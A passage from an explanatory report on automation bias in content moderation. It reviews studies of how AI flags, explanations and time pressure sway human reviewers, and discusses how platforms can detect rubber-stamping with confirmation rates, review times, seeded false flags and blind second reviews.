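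These are the model's estimates for the English edition, although the size of each jump is estimated from all 23 editions. At the lowest threshold, τ is 1.23, which means the dot multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.4. The last row is the least reliable because bots on some editions automatically revert edits above its threshold.

Users had to switch RCFilters on, and even then it hid the "maybe damaging" dots unless they changed a setting. Many people checking edits therefore never saw the dots, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger than the table suggests.

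### More attention or a different judgement

The dots could have led people to open edits they would otherwise have ignored, or they could have changed what people decided about edits they would have opened anyway. Only a change of judgement could be automation bias. The two combine as

revert rate = share of edits someone examines × share of examined edits they revert

Extra attention could explain the whole jump. For that to be true, people would have had to examine flagged edits three times as often as unflagged ones at the "maybe damaging" threshold, and nearly twice as often at the "likely damaging" threshold. That is possible if they examined no more than a third of the unflagged edits near the first threshold and about half of those near the second. The researchers had no record of which edits people opened, so they couldn't separate the effect of extra attention from any effect of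 the flag on the decision.

One comparison suggests that attention mattered. Wikipedia's volunteers already closely watch people who edit without an account. At the "likely damaging" threshold, a flag raised the revert rate for these unregistered editors from 33.5% to 50.2%, and for registered editors from 15.5% to 44.5%. The larger increase for registered editors is what we would expect if flags draw attention to edits that volunteers would otherwise have let past.

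A second comparison, among registered editors, went the other way. A "maybe damaging" flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without a user page, and from 4% to 7.4% for editors with one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteers may not single out editors without a user page, although these editors are often newcomers, whom volunteers might be expected to watch more closely too.

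The researchers also looked at how often a third person undid a revert, a sign that the revert was a mistake. If the dots were leading volunteers to revert good edits, third parties should have undone a larger share of the reverts. For unregistered editors, the share fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81% at "likely damaging" and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging", and did not clearly change at the lowest threshold. For editors without a user page, it did not clearly change at any threshold.

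TeBlunthuis and colleagues take this as evidence that flags lowered the false positive rate, the share of harmless edits that volunteers revert. That rate is the equivalent of f, but the figures above are shares of reverts, which can fall while f rises. Of 1,000 unregistered edits just below the "likely damaging" threshold, volunteers revert 335, and others later undo about 10 of those reverts. Of 1,000 just above it, volunteers revert 502, and others undo about 14. Harmless edits should be equally common on both sides of the threshold, so if the undone reverts are the mistaken ones, the flag raised f by more than a third.

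The flag also raised the number of reverts that nobody undid by half, from about 325 to 488. Good and bad reverts therefore grew in roughly similar proportions, as one would expect if volunteers examined more edits and judged them about as well as before. But the evidence is weak, because a revert counts as mistaken only if somebody notices it and cares enough to undo it, and that person may have seen the same flag.

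The extra attention a flag draws matters much less in a paid moderator's queue, since she has to decide on every item anyway, so the large jumps on Wikipedia are a poor guide to how far a flag would sway her. Wikipedia's volunteers also have no throughput target and can leave a doubtful edit for somebody else.

### The same adverts with and without AI findings

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting closer to a moderation queue, because its reviewers had to judge every item. The researchers work for Anoki, which uses AI to make 15-second product adverts from online catalogues. The videos often get details wrong, such as adding a pocket to a pair of trousers. Other AI models first check the scenes and list what they find, and then people compare each scene with the catalogue photographs.

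The reviewer accepts or rejects each finding with a thumbs up or down, so disagreeing takes no longer than agreeing. She can't submit her review until she has voted on every finding and played nearly all of the advert.

Five of the company's own reviewers checked 120 adverts with the findings on screen. Later, two people reviewed 60 of the same adverts with the findings hidden. One had never seen the adverts, and the other had reviewed them about two weeks earlier. When the findings were shown, a majority of an advert's reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. The two people who reviewed without the findings marked it as wrong in an average of 26% of scenes.

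The reviewer who saw the adverts both ways marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them. The researchers also split this person's marks into three batches of 20 adverts:

| AI findings | First 20 adverts | Middle 20 | Last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 61% | 50% | 59% |
| Hidden | 25% | 21% | 12% |

With the findings hidden, the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes in the first batch to 1.5 in the last. It looks as if this reviewer's attention faded and seeing the findings would have prevented that. The same reviewer had marked 59% of the scenes in the last adverts when the findings were on screen, so the quality of those adverts alone doesn't explain the change.

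But the fading was seen in only one reviewer, and the researchers added the analysis after reading the results. The other reviewer also sped up, from 4.3 minutes to 2.5, yet marked 31%, 37% and 30% of scenes in the three batches. The fading may be specific to the one reviewer, who had seen all the adverts before and may have been bored by them.

The gap between 58% and 26% is more reliable. It could mean either that the findings helped people see real defects or that they persuaded people to mark defects that weren't there. Reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about products. The company checked the AI's accuracy on a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing any AI output. Only 46% of the scenes the AI flagged in that set had a defect.

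Suppose the findings in the main review were no more accurate. Of every 100, 46 would have been right and 54 false. To accept 75, reviewers would have had to accept at least 29 false ones, even if they accepted all 46 right ones. That makes f, the share of false findings they accepted, at least 54%.

The main review probably had a higher share of defective scenes than the separate set, however, because the AI flagged 70% of its scenes and 47% of those in the separate set. In the separate set, the AI flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes and 30 of the 91 clean ones. If it was equally good at telling defective scenes from clean ones in the main review, about 65% of the scenes there were defective and 84% of its flags were right. Reviewers accepted 75% of the findings, so in that case they would, if anything, have rejected too many. Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how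 much of the acceptance was due to over-trust.

The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 findings about mispronounced words, which they could check by listening. They accepted 90% of the product findings about garbled text but only 61% of those about a wrong shape, colour, logo or marking.

The findings still strongly influenced the person who reviewed the adverts twice. The AI had flagged seven lines of narration in those 60 adverts for script problems. This reviewer marked all seven when the findings were shown and only one when they were hidden.

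The findings may also have made reviewers agree more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, reviewers who saw the findings scored 0.61 on whether the product was wrong, compared with 0.17 for the two who worked without them. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different versions of the measure and different groups of reviewers. But an employer who judged quality by agreement might have credited the findings with a big improvement, even if many of the extra marks were wrong. A moderator's quality score has the same weakness when her auditor sees the flag.

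### When disagreeing takes more work

On Anoki's screen, rejecting a finding took one click. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when disagreement takes more effort. They recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value attributed to an AI, with the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had actually chosen the values themselves to control the mistakes.

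The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. Participants who thought a value was wrong only had to say so in one group, but had to enter the correct value in the other. The researchers scored the last seven tables, three with correct values and four with wrong ones.

Having to supply the right value made people reject fewer of the AI's values, whether those values were right or wrong. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to say that a value was wrong, but the two groups were equally accurate once the researchers allowed for differences such as age and time spent.

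In moderation, accepting the AI's value corresponds to confirming a flag. Making disagreement harder raised both h, the share of true flags confirmed, and f, the share of false ones. With Δ for the change in each, the effect on accuracy is

change in accuracy = p × Δh − (1 − p) × Δf

In the experiment p was three-sevenths, because three of the seven values were right. A rise of ten percentage points in h and four in f, chosen here only as an illustration, would produce the two-point gain in accuracy. If 90% of the flags in a moderation queue were right, the same changes would raise accuracy by 8.6 points. An employer who made moderators write a justification whenever they cleared a flag might then see much better quality scores and conclude that the moderators had become more careful, although they would be removing more harmless posts.

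Confirming a flag can also take more work than clearing it, as it did for Facebook's moderators in Phoenix, who had to give a reason for each removal. Based on this experiment, the extra work should lower both h and f, so moderators would remove fewer harmless posts but leave up more violations. Chatterjee and colleagues propose giving every action the same number of steps, which would avoid favoring either answer. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether the AI is right and a second group make the corrections.

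The paper's abstract is more alarming than its results. According to the abstract, requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. It omits that people also rejected fewer correct ones and that accuracy didn't fall. In the body of the paper, the researchers describe only a weak tendency to avoid the extra work and call the results of their statistical models somewhat ambiguous.

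The experiment also tested a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate 10% of participants, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, or about 4% of the £1.95 they earned for the task. Some moderators earn half their pay in bonuses and could respond quite differently. Their bonuses may also depend on speed or an auditor's agreement, while the experiment's bonus rewarded only correct answers.

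Participants were also no better at catching the AI's later mistakes when its first three values were all wrong than when they were all right. This is a little surprising, though participants may not have noticed all three mistakes, and ten tables is a short test. A moderator who reviews 1,500 items in a shift has far longer to learn how often the software is wrong.

People with a favourable view of AI missed more of its mistakes and were less accurate than sceptics. The abstract calls this "dangerous overreliance" and ranks attitudes to AI as the strongest predictor of performance. But only 1,230 participants, fewer than half, had answered the survey on attitudes. The researchers also assigned the bonus at random but couldn't do the same with attitudes, so sceptics may have differed in other ways that made them better at the task. Participants who hadn't taken the survey did about as well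 as the more enthusiastic half of those who had.

The kind of mistake mattered much more than the form of the question. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. The false flag on the placard is like a mistake about the rules, because a moderator can see the slur and still fail to apply the exception for quotation.

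Every participant saw an AI suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes without one.

### Explanations that mislead

An explanation beside the flag might help if moderators struggle with mistakes that take some thought to find. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with language models, which found that whether this helps depends on the explanation. In the experiment, 454 crowdworkers acted as moderators and judged 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly prejudiced, and ten were harmless but looked offensive, often because of swearing.

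The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first saw only the posts, and the second also saw the name of the group each post supposedly targeted. The third read explanations by GPT-3.5, a language model, and the fourth read explanations the researchers had written.

On the subtly prejudiced posts, people were right 64.1% of the time with the researchers' explanations and 56.4% with GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 had explained only six of these ten posts correctly. It described one prejudiced post as harmless, and 39.8% of people who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. The wrong explanation therefore seems to have misled about one person in six.

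Those people left up a post that broke the rules, whereas a false flag might make people remove a harmless one. The experiment provides less evidence about that mistake, because GPT-3.5 gave a wrong explanation for only one of the ten harmless posts that looked offensive. Across all ten posts, people were right 77.7% of the time with GPT-3.5's explanations and 80.1% of the time with the researchers' explanations.

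Snapchat's experienced moderators, by contrast, were not measurably less accurate when false tags made harmless posts look hateful. Their training may have protected them, or a few tags on a post may be less persuasive than a sentence that sounds reasonable. Today's models presumably write fewer wrong explanations than GPT-3.5 did, but those might be harder to recognise.

Explanations also slowed decisions, from a median of 10.6 seconds without help to about 15. Seeing only the name of the targeted group, a word or two long, added about four seconds too. Zhang and colleagues think this delay is unlikely to come from reading and suggests extra mental effort. The name didn't make people more accurate, and 56% of those who saw it found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who read full explanations.

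A moderator with 17 seconds per item could hardly spare four of them for a hint that doesn't help. But experienced moderators may not slow down as much, since showing Snapchat's moderators the rule did not measurably change their speed.

### Showing what the flag leaves out

An explanation usually gives the reasons for the software's answer. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, propose training a language model to point out relevant information that the first recommendation doesn't reflect. The moderator learns from the flag that the photograph of the placard contains a slur. It would be more useful for her to know that the woman who posted it was condemning the slur.

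They measure how useful such a remark, or signal, is with a formula from decision theory:

value of a signal = best expected result using the recommendation and the signal − best expected result using the recommendation alone

Suppose software flags 100 posts for containing a slur, and 90 of them break the rule. A moderator who knows nothing else will be right most often if she confirms every flag, which gives her 90 correct decisions. Now suppose the screen also shows a note when a post seems to quote the slur in order to condemn it. The note appears on eight of the ten harmless posts and, by mistake, on two of the 90 violations. If she clears those ten posts and confirms the other 90 flags, she makes 96 correct decisions, six more than without the note. A note that the post contains a slur would not help her, because it would be true of all 100 posts.

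Guo and colleagues use this measure to train the model. They reward it for returning signals that are in the text and could improve the decision, and for returning nothing when there is nothing useful to add.

One of their tests was a content moderation experiment whose plan they published in advance. They report that their method improved people's decisions. But the recommendation in the moderation task represented the view of a particular group of human raters, so the result doesn't directly show how moderators would respond to a flag from software.

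The formula also assumes that the recipient makes the best possible use of the information. A hurried moderator might mechanically clear every post with the remark, just as the woman in India removed every word highlighted in yellow. Even then, she would make 96 correct decisions in the example, compared with 90 if she always followed the flag. Platforms could also hide the software's answer until the moderator has made her own decision, but she would need time to make one.

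### How close the studies come to paid moderation

None of these studies tested professional moderators with a speed target, and only the Wikipedia and advert studies compared decisions with and without a flag.

| Study | Reviewers | What they saw or had to do | Effect | Distance from paid moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeBlunthuis and colleagues | Wikipedia volunteers, 23 language editions | A coloured dot beside edits above a threshold | Reverts tripled at the lowest threshold and nearly doubled at the middle one | Far: volunteers choose what to examine and have no targets |
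| Agarwaal and colleagues | Five company reviewers with findings; two reviewers without | AI findings shown or hidden | Product marked wrong in 58% of scenes with findings, 26% without | Fairly close: they judged every item, but these were adverts and reviews took minutes |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowdworkers | Reject the AI's value, with or without supplying the right one | Fewer rejections, both justified and mistaken; accuracy 68% with the extra step, 66% without | Far: emissions tables, ten items each, no version without AI |
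| Zhang and colleagues | 454 crowdworkers | No help, the targeted group, or a full explanation | 64.1% right on subtle prejudice with expert explanations, 56.4% with GPT-3.5's | Moderate: real posts, but untrained reviewers and only 30 items |
| Guo and colleagues | Participants in a moderation experiment | Information that the recommendation left out | Better decisions, according to the researchers | Moderate: a moderation task, but the recommendation represented human raters |

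## Whether less time makes reviewers agree more

A flag may affect moderators who have speed targets differently from volunteers and crowdworkers who have none. Critics of the targets think a flag affects these moderators more, and that haste makes them follow the software, not just make more mistakes.

Carelessness and reliance on the flag are easy to confuse, because a moderator who wrongly confirms a false flag has also agreed with the software. Haste would raise f (the share of false flags she confirms) in either case, but h (the share of true flags she confirms) would fall if she were only being careless and hold steady if she were relying on the flag.

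### A model of a hurried decision

Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to describe quick choices between two answers. In this model, a marker sits on a line with "clear" at one end and "confirm" at the other. As a moderator reads a post, each thing she notices pushes the marker one way or the other, and she decides when it reaches an end. The pushes are noisy, but on average they move the marker towards the right answer, at a speed called the drift.

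The length of the line represents how much evidence the reviewer wants before she decides, so it is shorter when she hurries. The starting point represents which way she leans before she has read anything, and a flag may shift it towards "confirm".

Let b be the length of the line, z the distance from "clear" to the starting point, and v the drift, which is positive for a true flag and negative for a false one. With one unit of noise,

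chance of confirming = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2vb))

Suppose the drift is 1 towards the right answer and the marker starts 60% of the way to "confirm". The table shows what happens when a hurried moderator halves the line, and when she also relies more on the flag. The last column assumes that 90% of flags are right.

| Moderator | b | Start | h | f | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
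| Unhurried | 2 | 60% | 93% | 19% | 85% |
| Hurried | 1 | 60% | 81% | 36% | 76% |
| Hurried and leaning harder | 1 | 80% | 92% | 62% | 89% |

Halving the line cuts her average decision time, excluding loading and clicking, by about two-thirds. She confirms nearly twice as many false flags, but she also wrongly clears 19% of true flags, up from 7%. Because most flags are true, her overall confirmation rate falls. An employer who saw only that rate might think speed had made her more sceptical.

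The critics need evidence of the pattern in the last row, where f has more than tripled and h has hardly changed. If the lean grew until the marker started at the "confirm" end, the reviewer would confirm every flag before reading a word, which would be ratification. Haste can't produce ratification without a lean.

Extra time doesn't always help in this model. If a post contains no evidence either way, the drift is zero and the reviewer confirms 60% of the time, however long she looks. Moderators in India who saw comments without the surrounding conversation were in roughly that position. Extra time can also hurt if she misreads the evidence. Suppose she takes the placard for an attack, which gives a drift of 0.5 towards "confirm". She would then confirm that false flag 71% of the time when hurried and 81% when not.

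There is some direct evidence that advice works through the starting point. In a master's thesis, *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) fitted the model to decisions by 74 people about patterns resembling QR codes. Advice mainly shifted the starting point, and the lean towards agreement was stronger under time pressure. The results for AI advice gave the critics less support. People with enough time leaned against an AI that was right 60% of the time, and time pressure weakened that distrust. But time pressure didn't make them rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time, which is closer to the accuracy of the software in a good moderation queue.

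### When the AI answers first

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle gave the alien's symptoms and a set of treatment rules, and the participant chose from a list of medicines. Because the list included several wrong answers, a careless participant would often choose one that the AI hadn't recommended. This makes it easier to distinguish agreement with the AI from ordinary error than when the only choices are "confirm" and "clear".

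The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It was 70% accurate if the less effective medicines count as half right. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong or less effective recommendations that people accepted. This share is only roughly equivalent to f, since a hurried participant might check a less effective medicine, see that it works and settle for it.

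The researchers created time pressure with an on-screen clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero. Participants could continue after that without penalty.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the clock. When the AI's answer came first, overreliance was 51% without the clock and 56% with it. This is weak evidence that the clock increased overreliance, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight if the clock had no effect (p = 0.13).

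The design may have hidden a larger effect, because people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with the clock or without it.

| What participants saw | Overreliance, no clock | Overreliance, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, clock |
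|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer from the start | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 77% | 74% |
| The AI's answer after giving their own | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 79% | 76% |
| A random mix, including puzzles without AI | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 | 73% | 73% |
| No AI | – | – | 86 | 44 | 66% | 51% |

Time pressure clearly mattered this time when the AI's answer came first, raising overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). Accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 15 for people without AI. That suggests the hurried participants still accepted most of the AI's good recommendations, as the critics would expect, but the study's three measures (accuracy, time and overreliance) don't include how often they did so. In the mixed group, overreliance was slightly lower under time pressure.

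The carry-over between blocks may matter for moderators too. If people keep hurrying after the time limit is removed, a platform that relaxed its target for a week might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the target had never been the problem.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) offers better evidence on whether people kept accepting good advice. The researchers asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen. They first trained the participants and told them that the AI was 85% accurate. This was true of the training examples but not of the test, where the researchers reversed a correct prediction in eight of the 36 cases.

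People disagreed with 67% of these planted mistakes when they had 25 seconds per case, and with 48% when they had ten. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time whatever the limit. If haste had only made them careless, they should also have disagreed with more of those predictions, so they seem to have leaned more towards the AI. But they weren't agreeing blindly, because even with ten seconds they disagreed with planted mistakes nearly five times as often as with the AI's other predictions.

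The size of the effect is very uncertain. Each person saw only two planted mistakes under each limit, and given the margin of error, the 15-second difference could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points. Participants also had to wait for the time to run out before moving on, so answering quickly saved them no time. A moderator who has 17 seconds per item and confirms a flag after three saves 14 seconds for the rest of her queue, which gives her a further reason to agree.

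Extra time looked less helpful in a larger experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people. Participants could see three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had a chance to correct it. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and ten when it was high, while another had about 18 seconds for every case.

When the AI was both unsure and wrong, people with 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time and people with 18 seconds were right 36.4% of the time. People who had 25 seconds but no AI were right 61.8% of the time on the same predictions. Seeing the AI's wrong answer therefore lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points, while the extra seven seconds raised it by only about one. In the model's terms, the AI may have changed how people read the evidence as well as where they started.

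Another group also had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure, and saw a label marking its confidence as low. They were right 43.8% of the time. No group saw the label without the extra time, so the label alone may have produced this result, or people may have needed both.

Rastogi and colleagues argued mathematically that a team short of time should spend it on the cases where the AI is unsure. Their proof assumes that extra time improves decisions in those cases but not in cases where the AI is sure. The experiment gave that assumption little support. When the AI was sure, people given ten seconds agreed with it in 84% of cases, compared with 88% for those given 18 seconds. The researchers suspect that the ten-second group had come to distrust the AI, because they got longer limits only when its predictions were weak. Overall accuracy was about 61% in both groups.

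### When people decide first

A platform could keep its speed target but have moderators choose an answer before they see the AI's flag. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people under time pressure had an overreliance rate of 44% when they answered first, compared with 59% when they saw the AI's answer from the start. Without time pressure, the order made no clear difference. Answering first is slower, so employers are least likely to want it when time is short, which is when it helped most.

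Those people took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, about a third longer. If moderators slowed by the same proportion, one who decides 1,500 items in a shift would decide about 1,100. The delay may depend on the task. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the same two orders for people interpreting X-rays, and according to Swaroop and colleagues, the time they spent did not differ.

Some people may not need the slower order, in which they answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who relied too much on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised this group's accuracy from 55% to 70%, while the others did about as well either way. The researchers looked for this pattern after running the experiment, so it needs a separate test.

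Judging hotel reviews is closer to moderation than the alien medicine task is. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reports an experiment in which 302 crowdworkers judged whether reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right about half of the 24 reviews. For some reviews, participants could earn the 50-cent bonus only by giving the right answer within 30 seconds. They took 20 seconds on average for these, compared with 30 when they had no limit, so they hurried more than they had to.

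Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a few sentences by ChatGPT. In both groups, the time limit made people worse at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong and at correcting a wrong answer when the AI was right. Only the changes with ChatGPT's explanations were statistically significant. Among people who saw no explanation, the limit had little effect on how often they accepted good advice, but it also made them resist bad advice less often.

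Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit made people rely more on the AI, and one participant described doing so on the timed reviews. But people who rely more on an AI should accept more of its right answers, and participants who saw explanations accepted fewer under the time limit. Those participants' results look more like the carelessness of the hurried moderator in the model. The results without explanations fit the critics' claim better.

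The experiment also tested a penalty of 80 cents for each wrong answer. People spent 40% longer on their first judgement, but their accuracy hardly changed. People can barely tell these fake reviews from real ones (they are right about 55% of the time), so extra attention could do little to help. A stricter penalty for errors found in audits might likewise slow a moderator down without making her more accurate, if the post lacks the context she needs.

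The effect of a time limit also depends on when it applies. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of study time depended on the task. People with less time for the final decision were less likely to follow the AI's suggestion.

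This is the opposite of what critics of the targets would expect. A plausible explanation is that people in a hurry may stick with whichever answer they already have in mind. If they see the AI's answer first, that is probably the one they keep, whereas people who have already decided need time to reconsider. If a moderation screen showed the flag only after the moderator had chosen, a tight limit might make her ignore good flags along with bad ones.

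The alien experiment doesn't establish whether this explanation is right. Overreliance rose slightly under time pressure even when people answered first, but they were rushed at both stages, with 60 seconds to give the first answer and 20 seconds to change it.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these participants were crowdworkers. Trained professionals might resist bad advice better. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

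The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. They then counted how often an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing its incorrect estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) each with and without the countdown.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates that experts made with the AI, including those where it was right, so it isn't equivalent to f. It may also include changes that the AI didn't cause, because an expert who looks at the same image again after two weeks may cross the 25% line without any advice. No group repeated the task alone to show how often that happens. The sample is also small. If we treat the estimates as independent, the equal counts are compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction.

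When bad advice did overturn a correct judgement, the new estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that the countdown made automation bias more severe. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied so much that the difference could easily be chance.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence that the countdown made experts rely more on the AI. The paper uses an extended analysis to estimate how much the AI's number and the expert's own earlier number each contributed to the final estimate. Raising the AI's number by ten points raised the final estimate by 4.1 points without the countdown and 4.8 points with it. A separate measure of reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, a statistically significant increase.

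Experts may not have noticed the change. Their average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, according to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper on the same experiment.

Relying on the AI was often sensible. Experts working alone were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, those errors fell to 11.7 and 12.2. More experienced experts relied on it less, which is some reason to expect experienced moderators to do the same.

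This result is hard to translate into confirmed flags. A pathologist can move her estimate a few points towards the AI's number without crossing the 25% line, but a moderator has to choose one side or the other. A slightly stronger lean towards the AI would change the moderator's decision only on posts she already found doubtful. The time pressure in the study also differs from that of normal work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally have a pile of cases to finish rather than a countdown on each one. The same is true of a moderator with a daily target, who can save time on easy posts and spend it on the placard.

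### Changing the target for working moderators

None of these experiments varied the throughput targets of working moderators and measured how many false flags they confirmed. Data on quick and slow reviewers, such as the response times Beck and colleagues recorded in their emissions experiment, are a poor substitute. Agreeing with a machine usually takes less time than checking it, so people who agree often will be quicker even if nobody has hurried them.

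A platform could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning teams different speed targets. It would need to keep each target in place for weeks, since habits learned under time pressure can persist after the pressure ends. People with plenty of time would then have to work out which flags were false, without seeing the moderators' decisions.

The sample need not be large. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in f from 20% to 30%, the platform would need about 290 false flags under each target. If 90% of flags are right, that means about 2,900 flagged items per target, roughly as many as two of the moderators in India together decided in a shift. In practice the platform would need more moderators and more items, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other.

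Half of the moderators under each target should also work without seeing the flags. Their queue would have to include some unflagged posts, because otherwise they would know that the software had flagged every item. If the tighter target raised f and lowered h to the same extent in both halves, it would be making moderators careless. If f rose mainly among those who could see the flags, while their h stayed the same, the critics would be right that the target makes moderators follow the software.

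## How real review can be told from automatic approval

A moderator who reads a post and confirms the flag records the same decision as one who confirms it without reading. The difference shows when the flag is wrong, because a moderator who reads the post can notice the mistake. Platforms can check for this difference in several ways, but moderators or their employers can game all of them.

### What a platform already records

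A confirmation rate is most useful for comparing moderators who draw at random from the same queue, because flag precision is then the same for all of them. If most of a team confirm about 88% of flags and one moderator confirms 99.8%, her employer has a reason to check her work. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, took a similar view in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted companies to identify reviewers who both routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they assessed its output.

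The rate at which a moderator confirms the AI's flags is easy to game. If her employer treated any rate above 95% as suspicious, she could clear one flagged post in twenty at random. If 90% of flagged posts broke the rules, then for every 1,000 she would wrongly clear 45 and wrongly confirm 95. Her record would look better than if she had confirmed everything, but she would make 140 mistakes instead of 100.

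Platforms can use a minimum review time to catch a different kind of shortcut. They log when moderators open and close each item, and a moderator who confirms a flag on a one-minute video after three seconds can't have watched it, even at triple speed. For short text, platforms that applied a fixed minimum would accuse honest people, since the fastest moderator in the Snapchat experiment averaged under seven seconds a post.

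Moderators can meet a minimum review time without reading the item by opening it and waiting. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment had to wait for the clock to run out, but they still accepted many of the planted mistakes. A compulsory wait can still improve review, even if it doesn't identify the moderators who approve automatically. If neither button works for the first 15 seconds, reading during that time takes effort but doesn't slow the moderator down. The target has to allow for the wait, because 15 seconds for each of 1,500 items adds up to six and a quarter hours.

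For a comment that may be a joke between friends, it would be more useful to log whether the moderator opened the surrounding conversation, although she could open it without reading it.

### Planting false flags in the queue

A seeded item has a known right answer, and the platform adds it to the queue without telling the moderator. Seeded false flags measure f, the share of false flags a moderator confirms, far more directly than the records above.

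Suppose a platform gives two moderators 50 seeded false flags each. The first confirms 20% of false flags, so she should confirm about 10 of the 50. The second confirms 95%, so he should confirm 47 or 48. Both numbers will vary a little by chance, but the probability that the first moderator confirms 25 or more is about two in a million. If one item in every hundred is seeded, a moderator who decides 1,500 items a shift would finish the test in four shifts and spend less than five minutes a shift on it.

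Fifty items are too few to detect a small decline. A moderator whose f had risen from 20% to 30% would still confirm 10 or fewer of the 50 about 8% of the time. The platform would need to combine a whole team's results to find out whether a new target has made moderators slightly less careful.

The test also needs seeded true flags, because with only false flags, a moderator who cleared every post would get a perfect score. If a moderator confirmed 48 of 50 true flags and 47 of 50 false ones, the platform could conclude that her decisions barely depended on what was in the posts.

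Seeding false flags also gives moderators a reason to read. In the earlier example, where auditors checked 3% of decisions, a moderator had to spend 104 extra minutes reading for each audited error she avoided. If one item in a hundred were a seeded false flag, and confirming it always counted as an error, that time would fall to about 24 minutes, compared with 31 if auditors instead checked 10% of decisions without seeding.

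This works only if moderators don't recognise the seeded items. Someone who spotted 80% of them, cleared those and confirmed every other flag without reading the post would score the same as the careful reviewer. Seeded items are easy to spot when platforms reuse old posts, because colleagues can warn each other and the dates may reveal which posts are old.

The platform can also cheat, by choosing seeded items whose false flags a moderator can spot at a glance. Posts that users won back on appeal would make better seeded items, provided that people who had plenty of time and couldn't see the flag had rechecked them. The platform should keep moderators' answers to seeded items away from the users who wrote the posts and out of the software's training data.

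Airport security uses the reverse of this test. Screening software can insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to check whether the screener notices. Because most bags are harmless, a bored screener is likely to err by letting a weapon through. A bored moderator is more likely to remove a harmless post, since most flagged posts do break the rules. A platform that copied airports by planting only violations would not detect that mistake.

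No large platform appears to have published how its moderators handle seeded false flags. The nearest equivalent is Calabrese and colleagues' experiment with Snapchat moderators. It suggests that the method is practical with professionals, although these moderators knew they were in a study.

### A second opinion without the flag

A platform can also send a sample of flagged posts to a second moderator who sees neither the flag nor the first decision. TSPA calls the level of agreement between repeated reviews "consistency", and notes that vague policies and differences in training can lower it. Disagreement therefore doesn't always mean a moderator was careless.

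The number of disagreements between two moderators can be a poor guide to whether the first is really reviewing the flags. Suppose the second moderator is the careful reviewer from earlier, who confirms 95% of true flags and 20% of false ones. The table compares the results for 1,000 flags at 90% precision when the first moderator is equally careful and when she confirms everything.

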